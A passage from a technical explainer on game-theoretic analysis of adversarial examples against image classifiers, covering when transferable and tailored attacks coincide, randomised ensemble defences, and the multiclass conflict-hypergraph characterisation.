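The shift moves every input, including plus inputs at 3 that no permitted move could push across the boundary. Moving inputs that can't be flipped would lower the attacker's score in the penalised game. Here it carries no penalty, and it makes the attack transferable. An attack that moves only the inputs it can flip shifts plus inputs between 0 and 0.5 left by 0.5, and minus inputs between −0.5 and 0 right by 0.5. Against the boundary at 0, it does exactly as well as the full shift. But afterwards the strip from 0 to 0.5 contains only minus inputs, and the strip from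 −0.5 to 0 only plus inputs. A defender who swaps the labels of the two strips has an error rate of $Q(1.5) \approx 0.067$, which is lower than with no attack.

Both attacks are optimal against the best classifier, but only one of them transfers. When the sup-inf and inf-sup values are equal, a good transferable attack exists, though an attacker who tailors an attack to the best classifier won't necessarily find it.

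### When the attacker has to toss a coin

In a pairing, identical inputs can have different partners, so the attacker may have to send them to different places. In the three-position example, half of all inputs are minus inputs at 0, a quarter are plus inputs at −1, and a quarter are plus inputs at 1. If inputs can instead move to any point on the line within $\varepsilon = 0.5$, with no penalty, a plus input at −1 can meet a minus input only at −0.5, and a plus input at 1 can meet one only at 0.5.

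An attacker who must treat identical inputs alike has to send all the minus inputs to the same point, where they meet at most one of the two plus groups. The defender can then hold the error rate to 1/4. If the attacker instead tosses a fair coin for each minus input, half of them meet each plus group. Both meeting points then hold equal amounts of plus and minus, so every classifier gets half of the data wrong. The inf-sup value is also 1/2, so random attacks close the gap of 1/4 between sup-inf and inf-sup.

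Pydi and Jog let the attacker randomize by choosing a distribution of altered inputs for each class, which they count as a single pure strategy. The defender still uses one fixed classifier. A tailored attack never needs randomness, because some deterministic attack is always among the best against a known classifier.

### What the conditions are for

For inputs in ordinary Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are equal and that a best attack and a best classifier both exist. The game therefore has an equilibrium, unlike the penalised game of Pinot and colleagues. This equilibrium depends on the attacker being able to use the whole budget.

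Suppose the plus inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the minus inputs evenly from 1 to 2, again with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Shifting the plus inputs right by 0.5 and the minus inputs left by 0.5 makes the two distributions identical, so every classifier gets half the inputs wrong. If moves had to be strictly shorter than 0.5, the average plus input would stay below 1 and the average minus input above 1, so the two distributions could never coincide. The attacker could still push the error rate arbitrarily close to 1/2, so both values would still be 1/2, but there would be no best transferable attack and no equilibrium.

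The $2\varepsilon$ in the formula relies on an assumption in Pydi and Jog's general theorem that any two inputs have a point exactly halfway between them. This fails in their example of a space where all distinct points are at distance 1 from each other. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can't move any point in that space, but every pair is within $2\varepsilon$, so the formula wrongly gives 1/2 even for classes that never overlap. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the attacker can move both inputs to the same point. The distinction rarely matters for digital images, because if the budget is a whole number of brightness levels per pixel, the attacker can always move two images at most $2\varepsilon$ apart to the same image by rounding their midpoint.

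In these general spaces, Pydi and Jog's theorem does not guarantee that a best classifier exists. Bhagoji and colleagues show that one exists for equally common classes if the set of points an adversary can move an input to is closed and does not suddenly grow when the input changes slightly. Closed balls in Euclidean space satisfy both conditions.

Pydi and Jog show that, even when a classifier's plus region has a well-defined probability, the set of inputs from which the attacker can reach the wrong label may not be measurable, meaning that standard probability theory assigns it no probability. The adversarial risk is then undefined, and so is any minimum over classifiers. They fix this by assigning probabilities to a slightly larger family of sets. An earlier fix also counted inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a region that doesn't contain its edge, which gives the attacker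 moves beyond the budget. These extra inputs have probability zero when the data have densities in Euclidean space.

The strictest condition is that the defender may use any measurable classifier. If the defender is limited to a smaller class, the pairing attack still guarantees $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D)$, but a tailored attack may do better, so the formula is only a lower bound.

That bound can be very low for real images. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three standard collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and computed the best pairing. The classes were so far apart, measured by the largest change to any pixel, that the bound was almost always zero. It rose to 1/2 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A finite sample tends to understate the bound, because the best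 classifier for the sample can fit its peculiarities. Even so, at the budgets researchers normally use, the two numbers that the theorem equates may well both be close to zero. The theorem would then be little help in understanding attacks on real networks, whose adversarial risk is far higher.

The bound was more informative with straight-line distance. Networks trained on adversarial examples did worse than the bound, and the difference grew with the budget. Training did not converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

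### Convex losses and convex classes

The order of moves can also be irrelevant for a restricted class of classifiers, if the score is a suitable training loss instead of a count of errors. A training loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the numerical output $f(x)$ fits the label $y$. Bose and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two outputs is at most the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both qualify. They also assume that the class $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so that averaging the outputs of two of its members gives another member. The attacker may use any measurable rule $g$ within the budget, including one that depends on a random number $z$. Their Proposition 1 then states that

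$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{g} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\big] = \max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\big].$$

The proof replaces each attack by the distribution of altered inputs it produces.

1. The expected loss is linear in that distribution. It is convex in $f$, because $\ell$ is.
2. The possible distributions form a convex set. To mix two attacks, the attacker tosses a coin for each input and uses one attack or the other.
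3. The set is also compact, so a sequence of attacks always has a subsequence that approaches some permitted attack.
4. A minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 then allows the two players to swap places.

Fan's theorem also requires that when a sequence of attacks converges, the limiting attack scores at least as high as the limit of the sequence's scores. Bose and colleagues do not check this. Continuous classifiers on a bounded set of inputs meet the requirement. A classifier whose output jumps may not, because the loss can be high arbitrarily close to the jump and low at the jump itself. Their proof is therefore incomplete for the class of all measurable functions, which they list as one of their two main cases.

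The photograph of a cat with two altered copies, A and B, shows how making the class of classifiers convex can close the gap. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is the squared error. One classifier outputs 0 on A and 1 on B, and the other does the reverse. If the class contains only these two, a tailored attack always achieves a loss of 1, while an attacker who moves first does best by choosing A or B with equal probability, for an expected loss of 1/2. If the class also includes every weighted average of the two classifiers, the even average outputs 1/2 on both copies, so no attack on it can achieve a loss above 1/4. An attacker who moves first can also guarantee an expected loss of at least 1/4 with the same random choice, so the gap is zero.

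Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class. Averaging the outputs of two networks generally requires running both, which takes a network about twice as wide. Averaging their weights gives a different function. For example, a network with one hidden unit can compute $\max(x, 0)$ or $\max(-x, 0)$, but their average is $|x|/2$, which needs two hidden units. Bose and colleagues argue that networks should still come close to the equilibrium, because large ones can approximate almost any function and the class is "almost convex". They do not prove this, and the proposition does not bound the gap for a particular architecture.

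### The best attack on linear classifiers

The other main case is a class of linear classifiers, which is convex, and there Bose and colleagues can write down the best attack. Let the labels be $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, let the classifier compute $w \cdot x$ for a list of weights $w$, and let the loss be the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$. The attacker may change each coordinate of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Against known weights, the best attack moves each coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction, which lowers $y\, w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. A defender who moves first therefore minimises

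$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1})\big].$$

Call the solution $w^*$. If none of its entries is zero, Proposition 2 gives the equilibrium attack as

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\, \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

This is the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues applied to $w^*$, and for a linear classifier it shifts all the inputs of a class by the same amount. $w^*$ is also the best response to this attack. If the attack stays fixed and the weights change slightly, without any changing sign, then $\|w\|_1$ equals $w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w^*)$, so the loss is the same as under an attack tailored to the new weights. Since $w^*$ minimises the tailored loss, it is a local minimum of the loss under the fixed attack. That loss is convex, so the minimum is global.

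The argument breaks down if a weight is zero, because the sign of that weight is undefined. The attacker then may have to use only part of the budget on that coordinate. This happens if the Gaussian example has a second, weaker feature, independent of the first, with mean 0.3 for plus inputs and −0.3 for minus inputs. The best attack, according to the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for this kind of attacker, shifts the first feature by 0.5 but the second by only 0.3. This erases the difference between the classes in the second feature, so the best classifier gives it a weight of zero, and the error rate is 0.309, as before. If the attacker shifted the second feature by the full 0.5, its mean for plus inputs would fall below its mean for minus inputs, and a defender who gave the feature a negative weight could lower the error rate to about 0.295.

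The best transferable attack depends on the class of classifiers it has to beat. Bose and colleagues computed attacks on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. The best attack moved each crescent as a block against linear classifiers, but pushed the corners of the crescents towards each other against classifiers that could draw curved boundaries.

### Training losses and transfer

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) considers two classes and lets the defender use any measurable function, as in Pydi and Jog's theorem. The function outputs a number whose sign determines the label. The score is a training loss, as in the work of Bose and colleagues. In practice, training minimises such a loss as a substitute for the number of errors, which is computationally intractable to minimise directly.

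The loss is $\phi(f(x))$ for a plus input and $\phi(-f(x))$ for a minus input. Frank and Niles-Weed assume that $\phi$ is never negative, never increases, tends to zero for large outputs, and takes the lower value wherever it jumps. It doesn't have to be convex. They also assume that inputs lie in Euclidean space and that the adversary can move each input anywhere within a closed ball around it. Under these conditions, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. For the logistic loss, this also settles the two-class version of the case that Bose and colleagues' proof leaves incomplete.

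The proof first lets the defender choose the losses for plus and minus inputs separately at each point, subject to limits that any actual function must satisfy. This relaxed problem is convex even when $\phi$ is not, so classical duality theory applies. Frank and Niles-Weed then build an actual function that does as well as the relaxed solution.

They also prove that a best attack and a best function exist, provided the function may output plus or minus infinity. Otherwise, a best function may not exist. If the classes are far enough apart, larger outputs always reduce the exponential loss $e^{-f(x)}$ further, so no finite function is best.

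Frank and Niles-Weed explain transfer with a "complementary slackness" theorem. A function $f^*$ and an attack $P^*$ are both optimal exactly when they are best responses to each other: $P^*$ is a worst-case attack on $f^*$, and $f^*$ has the lowest possible loss on the inputs that $P^*$ produces. This holds for any optimal attack and any optimal function, so a single optimal attack is a worst-case attack on every optimal classifier, however much the classifiers differ internally. Frank and Niles-Weed also show that some attack is optimal for all the permitted losses at once, so the same attack can be the worst case even for optimal classifiers trained with different losses.

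Real networks do not reach the exact minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed say only that "one would expect" the attack to succeed against a network that comes close, but in terms of loss this follows directly from the equality of the two values. Call the common value $V$, write $L(f, P)$ for the expected loss of $f$ under attack $P$, and suppose that the worst attack on a network $g$ achieves at most $V + \delta$. Since $P^*$ guarantees at least $V$ against every function,

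$$V \le L(g, P^*) \le \sup_P L(g, P) \le V + \delta.$$

The attack $P^*$ is therefore within $\delta$ of the best attack tailored to $g$.

This explains transfer only between networks that are already close to the best possible robustness. Most of the early transfer experiments used undefended networks, which have a large $\delta$. For these networks, the only guarantee is that $P^*$ achieves at least $V$, and $V$ may be close to zero if the classes are well separated.

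Those experiments also used attacks tailored to a surrogate model, not $P^*$, and computing $P^*$ is an open problem, according to Frank and Niles-Weed. The theorem does not imply that a best attack on one optimal function is also a best attack on the others. In the Gaussian example with errors as the score, the attack that moved only the inputs it could flip was optimal against the best classifier but very poor against another. That attack is not optimal with the logistic loss, because the best function is then $f^*(x) = x$, and pushing an input towards the wrong side raises the loss even if the predicted label stays the same. The only best attack on $f^*$ is the full shift, which does transfer.

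A guarantee about loss does not necessarily hold for errors. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result by Meunier and others showing that, for some losses used in practice, minimizing the adversarial loss does not minimize the adversarial risk.

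## Does choosing the classifier at random remove the gap?

In theory, the gap between the sup-inf and inf-sup values disappears for almost any class of classifiers if the defender may draw a classifier at random for each input and the attacker may randomise too. The attacker knows which classifiers are in the mixture and how likely each one is, but not which one the defender will draw. In practice, mixtures of neural networks have improved robustness by a few percentage points, and the first large gain researchers reported came from testing with a weak attack.

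### Two classifiers and two coins

Meunier and colleagues show the effect of randomness on the three-position data, where half the inputs are minus and sit at 0, and the rest are plus and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker has a budget of 1 and, this time, no penalty on moves. The defender has only two classifiers. The left classifier labels points below −1/2 plus and points above it minus, and the right classifier labels points above 1/2 plus and points below it minus. Without an attack, each has an error rate of 1/4 because it misses one group of plus inputs.

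An attacker who knows it faces the left classifier moves the minus inputs to −1 and the plus inputs at −1 to 0. The classifier already misclassifies the plus inputs at 1, so it now gets every input wrong. The mirror-image attack does the same to the right classifier, and the inf-sup value is 1.

If the attacker moves first, it can send all the plus inputs to 0, where both classifiers label them minus. But it must also send all the minus inputs to a single point, and no point makes both classifiers mislabel them. The defender picks the classifier that labels the minus inputs correctly, so the sup-inf value is 1/2.

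Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to choose between the classifiers. The plus inputs at 0 are still misclassified, but each minus input is misclassified only half the time, wherever the attacker sends it. The adversarial risk falls from 1 to 3/4. An attacker who moves first can also toss a coin for each minus input and send it to −1 or 1. Each classifier then gets half of the minus inputs wrong, which raises the risk the attacker can guarantee from 1/2 to 3/4.

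| Who may randomise | Sup-inf value | Inf-sup value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Attacker only | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Defender only | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Both players | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Randomizing helps only the player who moves first, because the second player can always do as well with a fixed choice. Randomizing the attack therefore changes only the sup-inf value, and randomizing the classifier changes only the inf-sup value. In this example, the gap closes only if both players randomize.

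### Why the two values meet

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues extends this to any number of labels and any class of classifiers, including neural networks of a fixed architecture. It requires closed balls in the input space to be compact, as they are in ordinary Euclidean space. The loss must be bounded, and if a sequence of inputs approaches a point, the loss at that point must be at least as high as the limit of the losses along the sequence. Counting errors meets this last condition for two-class networks with continuous activation functions, provided that an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error.

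The proof follows that of Bose and colleagues. The distributions of altered inputs that the attacker can produce form a compact convex set, and Ky Fan's minimax theorem then shows that the order in which the players move does not change the value of the game. Bose and colleagues had to assume that the class of classifiers was convex. Here it need not be, because the defender now chooses a probability distribution over the class, and an average of two distributions is another distribution. The score is linear in that distribution, since it is an average over the classifiers in the mixture. The condition on the loss also guarantees the requirement of Fan's theorem that Bose and colleagues did not check.

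A best mixture exists if the class is finite, but with an infinite class the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the common value.

The theorem makes transferable attacks as strong as tailored attacks only against the best mixture of classifiers. Against a single classifier, a tailored attack can still be stronger. In the example, the best transferable attack scores 3/4 against either classifier, while a tailored attack scores 1.

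### How much a mixture gains

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for the benefit of mixing. For each input, take the share of the mixture, by probability, that the attacker could fool if it knew which classifier it faced. Subtract the largest share that it can fool with a single altered input. They call the difference the matching-penny gap $\pi(x,y)$, after the coin game. If $\mu$ is the distribution from which the defender draws, then

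$$R_\varepsilon(\text{mixture}) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average adversarial risk of the members, which is 1 in the two-classifier example. For a minus input, the attacker can fool either classifier but only half of the mixture at once, so $\pi$ is 1/2. For a plus input, $\pi$ is zero, because the move to 0 fools both classifiers. Minus inputs make up half of the data, so $\pi$ averages 1/4 and the formula gives $1 - 1/4 = 3/4$.

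A mixture is never worse than the average of its members, but it can be worse than the best of them. It beats the best classifier in the class only if the expected matching-penny gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best risk, so mixing a robust classifier with a fragile one is usually a bad idea.

Choosing the classifier at random can remove all of the adversarial risk, none of it, or any amount in between, depending on the classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single input surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers, each of which misclassifies only one point within the attacker's budget, with no two misclassifying the same point. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, but choosing uniformly among them gives a risk of 0. Mixing gains nothing when the classifiers have parallel boundaries, such as those that label the interval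 from $-r$ to $r$ plus, for various $r$. Whenever the attacker can fool each of two such classifiers on the same input, one altered input fools both.

Their example with linear classifiers lies in between. Half of the data are at a plus point, (0, 1), and a sixth are at each of three minus points: (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The budget is 1. A straight boundary that protects the plus point can protect only one minus point, so the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3.

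Two of these best classifiers have sloping boundaries that mirror each other. Both protect the plus point. One also protects the left minus point, and the other protects the right one. Both are vulnerable at (0, −2), but to different moves. If a fair coin decides which one is used, the attacker succeeds half the time at each of the three minus points, and the risk falls to $3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1/4$.

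These figures assume one attempt per input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that other researchers consider an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt on an input works half the time and the defender randomly draws a new classifier each time, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%.

### Replacing the coin with a vote

In the linear example, a deterministic classifier can achieve an adversarial risk of zero, which is much better than the coin. It labels a point plus only if both linear classifiers do, so its plus region is a wedge. The plus point is safe because both classifiers protect it. The left and right minus points are safe because at least one classifier protects each of them, and the bottom minus point is safe because no permitted move fools both classifiers at once.

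The alternative is to label a point plus if either classifier does. All three minus points are then vulnerable, so the risk is 1/2. The average of the two risks is 1/4, the same as the risk of the mixture, and this is not a coincidence. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, for any mixture there is a deterministic classifier with equal or lower risk.

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the mixture labels $x$ plus. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classifier that labels $x$ plus if $p(x) > t$. Drawing $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 reproduces the mixture, since it labels $x$ plus with probability $p(x)$. But the regions that these threshold classifiers label plus are nested inside one another, as in the example with parallel boundaries. To attack a minus input, the attacker moves it to the point within reach where $p$ is highest, and this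 fools every threshold classifier that any permitted move could fool. For a plus input, it looks for the lowest $p$. The matching-penny gap between the threshold classifiers is therefore zero, and the risk of the mixture is the plain average of their risks. At least one of them must be as good as the average. (With three or more classes, this result can fail.)

Each threshold classifier is a weighted vote of the mixture's members. The best such vote may lie outside the defender's original class. For example, a vote among half-planes can produce a wedge, and a vote among five networks is a larger model than any one of them. If the class already contains all unions and intersections of its members' plus regions, mixing finitely many of them cannot lower the best risk. The class of all measurable classifiers has this property, which fits Pydi and Jog's result that the gap is zero for this class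 even though the defender uses a single fixed classifier.

The same argument applies to defences that add random noise to an input before classifying it. Their deterministic counterpart is a form of randomized smoothing, which labels an input according to how often each label is predicted when noise is added.

In the example of Meunier and colleagues, one vote is the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data, which has an adversarial risk of 1, and the other is the constant classifier "always minus", which has a risk of 1/2. The mixture's risk is again the average of the two, 3/4. This is lower than the risk of either original classifier but higher than that of "always minus".

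### When altering inputs has a price

Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better, which seems to contradict the result about votes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the results against randomisation apply to very large classes of classifiers, while real defenders work with smaller ones. That explains the examples with linear classifiers but not Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because its class consists of all classifiers that come from continuous functions and already contains every weighted vote of its members. In that theorem, mixtures do better because of the penalty on the attacker.

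In the three-position example with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ per altered input, the sup-inf value is 0.4, but a tailored attack can score at least 0.5 against any deterministic classifier. Suppose the defender instead uses the classifier that is perfect on unaltered data with probability 0.2, "always plus" with probability 0.4 and "always minus" with probability 0.4. If the attacker leaves an input alone, this mixture gets it wrong with probability 0.4. If the attacker moves the input to a position that belongs to the other class, the probability of an error rises to 0.6, but the penalty reduces the score by 0.2. Every attack therefore scores 0.4, whether or not it is random, and the gap closes. For other values of $\lambda$, probabilities of $\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)/2$ and $(1-\lambda)/2$ limit every attack's score to the sup-inf value of $(1-\lambda)/2$.

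The votes of this mixture are the same three classifiers with the same probabilities. Their tailored scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, with a weighted average of 0.56, above the mixture's 0.4. The argument about votes fails because the attacker must now also decide whether to move an input. The best place to send it is still the same for all three classifiers, but moving it is worth the penalty only against the first. An attacker who cannot see the draw must decide without knowing whether the move will matter. The penalty therefore creates another game of matching pennies.

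The proof of Pinot and colleagues depends on the same effect. They combine a classifier $h_1$ with a second classifier $h_2$, the best response to the best attack on $h_1$. Under the mass penalty, $h_1$ must be chosen with probability greater than both $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. The probability of $h_2$ is then below $\lambda$, so the penalty for a move that fools only $h_2$ exceeds the attacker's gain. The defender can therefore add $h_2$ without giving the attacker any new move worth making. The probability that the theorem allows for $h_2$ approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, and the theorem gives no result without a penalty.

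In 2020, it was not known whether mixtures close the penalised gap completely. *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution* (Carlier and Sylvestre, 2025) studies a game in which the attacker incurs a transport cost $c(x,z)$ for turning an input $x$ into $z$. The cost may be infinite, so this includes games with a perturbation budget. There are two classes, the input space is compact, and the classifier outputs a number $h(x)$ that varies continuously with $x$. For any convex training loss, the sup-inf and inf-sup values are equal and a best attack exists.

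If the loss is the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\,h(x))$, with labels $y = \pm 1$, this also settles the question for errors. Clipping $h$ to $[-1, 1]$ never raises this loss. If the defender then labels $x$ as $+1$ with probability $(1 + h(x))/2$, the hinge loss is exactly twice the probability of an error. The defender can do this by drawing a threshold uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ and choosing $+1$ when $h(x)$ exceeds it, which amounts to mixing infinitely many classifiers from Pinot and colleagues' class. On a compact input space, mixtures therefore close the gap for both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties, and the strict inequality between transferable and tailored attacks in that game holds only for deterministic defenders.

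Equal values still do not guarantee an equilibrium. Carlier and Sylvestre prove that one exists, with a continuous $h$, if the cost is continuous and the loss meets some mild conditions, which the hinge loss does. The continuity condition holds for a cost proportional to distance, but not for a perturbation budget, where the cost jumps to infinity once a move exceeds the budget.

### Boosted adversarial training

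Pinot and colleagues based a defence called boosted adversarial training on their theorem. They first trained a network on its own adversarial examples, which is standard adversarial training. They then trained a second network, in the ordinary way, on adversarial examples made for the first. For each input, the defence used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

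They tested it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times and brings the image back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. To attack the mixture, they followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 out of 255 per pixel value, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the accuracies were 0.40 and 0.26.

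Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack was too weak. Whether a classifier makes an error depends on which side of its decision boundary the image falls, and raising the average loss may not push the image across any boundary. For linear classifiers, they proved that each step of the attack targets an auxiliary classifier, a blend of the mixture's members that may not itself be in the mixture.

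Suppose one classifier errs once an input has moved 0.9 to the right, and another errs once it has moved 0.9 upwards. The attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of at most 1, and the defender chooses between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin. Moving right by 1 fools the first classifier and makes the mixture wrong half the time. The gradient of the average loss points diagonally, so the attack moves the input about 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier. With the logistic loss, the diagonal move has a higher average loss than the move to the right, so searching longer would not help. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw something similar with real networks, where restarting the old attack from ten random points made it slightly less effective.

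Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. It estimates the shortest route across that classifier's boundary, adds a large enough step in that direction to the current change, and keeps the result only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. It then repeats this from the new point. For linear classifiers that all label an input correctly, a single pass is guaranteed to find a change within the budget that fools at least one of them, if one exists.

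They trained pairs of networks by Pinot and colleagues' method and ran both attacks on the same pairs. With ResNet-20, a small image network, the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7% accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent. Across five architectures, the pairs' accuracy at this budget was 14 to 20 percentage points lower under ARC than under the old attack, and each pair was less accurate than its single network. The comparison with single networks is slightly uneven, because their figures come from a different attack. But when the researchers varied the odds for the ResNet-20 pair and measured everything with ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

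A rough calculation also casts doubt on the original 0.55. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that the second network in this defence has an adversarial risk of 1, so an attacker can fool it on every input. The attacker can fool the first network on at least 58% of inputs, which limits the mixture's accuracy on those inputs to 0.2. On the other 42%, the attacker can fool the second network instead, which limits the accuracy to 0.8. The overall accuracy is then at most $0.58 \times 0.2 + 0.42 \times 0.8$, or about 0.45.

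### What mixtures of networks have achieved

ARC also broke a mixture of three networks that looked like a good case of matching pennies. The networks came from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks tailored to the others, but had no defence against attacks tailored to itself. If no altered image could fool two of them at once, an equal mixture would be at least two-thirds accurate on images that all three normally get right. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured an accuracy of 43.4% under the old attack and 14.9% under ARC. For most images, then, a single change fools most or all of the networks, but attacks tailored to one network rarely find it, so failed transfer between models is weak evidence that no transferable attack exists.

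Their follow-up paper works out when mixing two classifiers helps. A mixture beats both classifiers when the attacker can fool either one, but not both at once, on a share of inputs larger than the difference between the two adversarial risks. In that case, it is best to choose each classifier with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the defender should always use the more robust one. Boosted adversarial training misses this condition by a wide margin because its second network is much less robust than its first. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that had looked best under the old attack cannot be the only optimum for any pair of classifiers.

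Dbouk and Shanbhag then designed BARRE, a training method meant to keep every member of the mixture robust. It trains networks one after another, each on attacks against the mixture so far, including the new network. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, against 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Five networks adversarially trained separately, from different random starting points, reached 45.8% as a mixture, so most of the gain does not depend on BARRE's training method. Meunier and colleagues had earlier reported gains of just over one percentage point from their mixtures. Training took four times as long as usual for two networks and twelve times as long for four networks.

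These gains are far below the theoretical limit. A mixture of $M$ classifiers, each with adversarial risk $r$, can have a risk as low as $r/M$ if the attacker can never fool two of them with the same change. For five networks as robust as the single one above, this limit would be a risk of about 12%, or an accuracy of 88%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the shortfall to transfer, since changes that fool one network often fool the others too.

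The clearer practical benefit of a mixture is that it needs less computation. A vote runs every network on each image, while a mixture runs only one. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-20 networks combined by MRBoost, a leading deterministic method, reached 46.3% with 324 million operations per image. A BARRE mixture of four reached 46.4% with 81 million.

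## Why does a gap appear with more than two classes?

With three or more classes, a tailored attack can do strictly better than any transferable one, even if there is no penalty for altering inputs and the defender may use any classifier. For finite data, this can happen only when conflicts between classes form a loop with an odd number of inputs, such as a triangle. A deterministic classifier does worse than a randomised one on some of these loops.

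### Three inputs that can meet only in pairs

In one example, three inputs lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Each belongs to a different class, a, b or c, and makes up a third of the data. An adversary with a budget of 0.55 can move any two inputs to the midpoint of the side between them, which is 0.5 from each. It cannot move all three to the same point, because even the best common point, the centre of the triangle, is about 0.577 from each corner.

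A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the three inputs. To protect the input of class a, it must give the label a to everything within 0.55 of that corner, including the midpoints of the two adjoining sides. The attacker can then move the other two inputs to those midpoints, where the classifier gets them wrong. The lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore 2/3, which the constant classifier "always a" achieves. If the classifier instead divides the midpoints evenly, giving the label a to the one between a and b, b to the one between b and c, and c to the one between c and a, the attacker can move every input to a midpoint with the wrong label, and the adversarial risk is 1.

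An attacker who moves first can send each input, with equal probability, to either of the two midpoints within reach. Each midpoint then holds equal amounts of two classes, so every classifier misclassifies at least half of the data.

No transferable attack can guarantee an error rate above 1/2. At any point that two of the inputs can reach, the defender can choose between their classes with a fair coin toss, and everywhere else it can use the class of the only input that can reach that point. Each input then gets the right label at least half the time, wherever the attacker moves it. This randomised classifier is an average of deterministic ones, so against any given attack at least one deterministic classifier has an error rate of 1/2 or less. The sup-inf value is therefore 1/2. Since the inf-sup value is 2/3, the gap is 1/6.

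If the budget rises to 0.58, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre, where any label is wrong for two of them. This raises the sup-inf value to 2/3, which the inf-sup value had already reached, so the gap disappears.

The gap does not require each class to be a single point. If each class fills a small disc of radius 0.02 around its corner, the attacker can still move any two inputs from different classes to the same point, but not three, so both values stay the same. The attacker also no longer needs to randomize, because it can send half of each disc to one midpoint and half to the other.

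García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim solved this example for classes of any size in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. Let $p$ be the share of the most common class. The best deterministic classifier always predicts that class and has an adversarial risk of $1 - p$. If $p$ is at least 1/2, a transferable attack achieves the same risk by pairing every input of the other two classes with an input of the most common class. If $p$ is below 1/2, the attacker can split the three classes so that each midpoint holds equal amounts of two of them, which guarantees a risk of 1/2. The gap is then $1/2 - p$ and is largest when the classes are equally common.

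### Conflicts as a packing problem

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found the same triangle independently. They also introduced the conflict hypergraph, from which both values can be calculated for any finite data set. Its vertices are the labelled inputs, and its hyperedges, which can join more than two vertices, are called conflicts. A set of inputs forms a conflict if they all have different classes and the attacker can move them all to the same point. The triangle has three pairwise conflicts at a budget of 0.55, and at 0.58 it also has a conflict between all three inputs.

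Let $p_i$ be the probability of input $i$. For a deterministic classifier, let $q_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets that input right wherever the attacker moves it, and 0 otherwise. The classifier gives only one label to the common place of a conflict $e$, so it can protect at most one of the inputs involved:

$$\sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every conflict } e.$$

Any selection of inputs that respects these limits also corresponds to a classifier, which assigns each selected input's label to every point the adversary can reach from it. No point receives two different labels, because two inputs of different classes that can reach the same point are in conflict and cannot both be selected. The best deterministic classifier therefore maximizes $\sum_i p_i q_i$ within the limits. This is the set-packing problem, and the inf-sup value is 1 minus its maximum.

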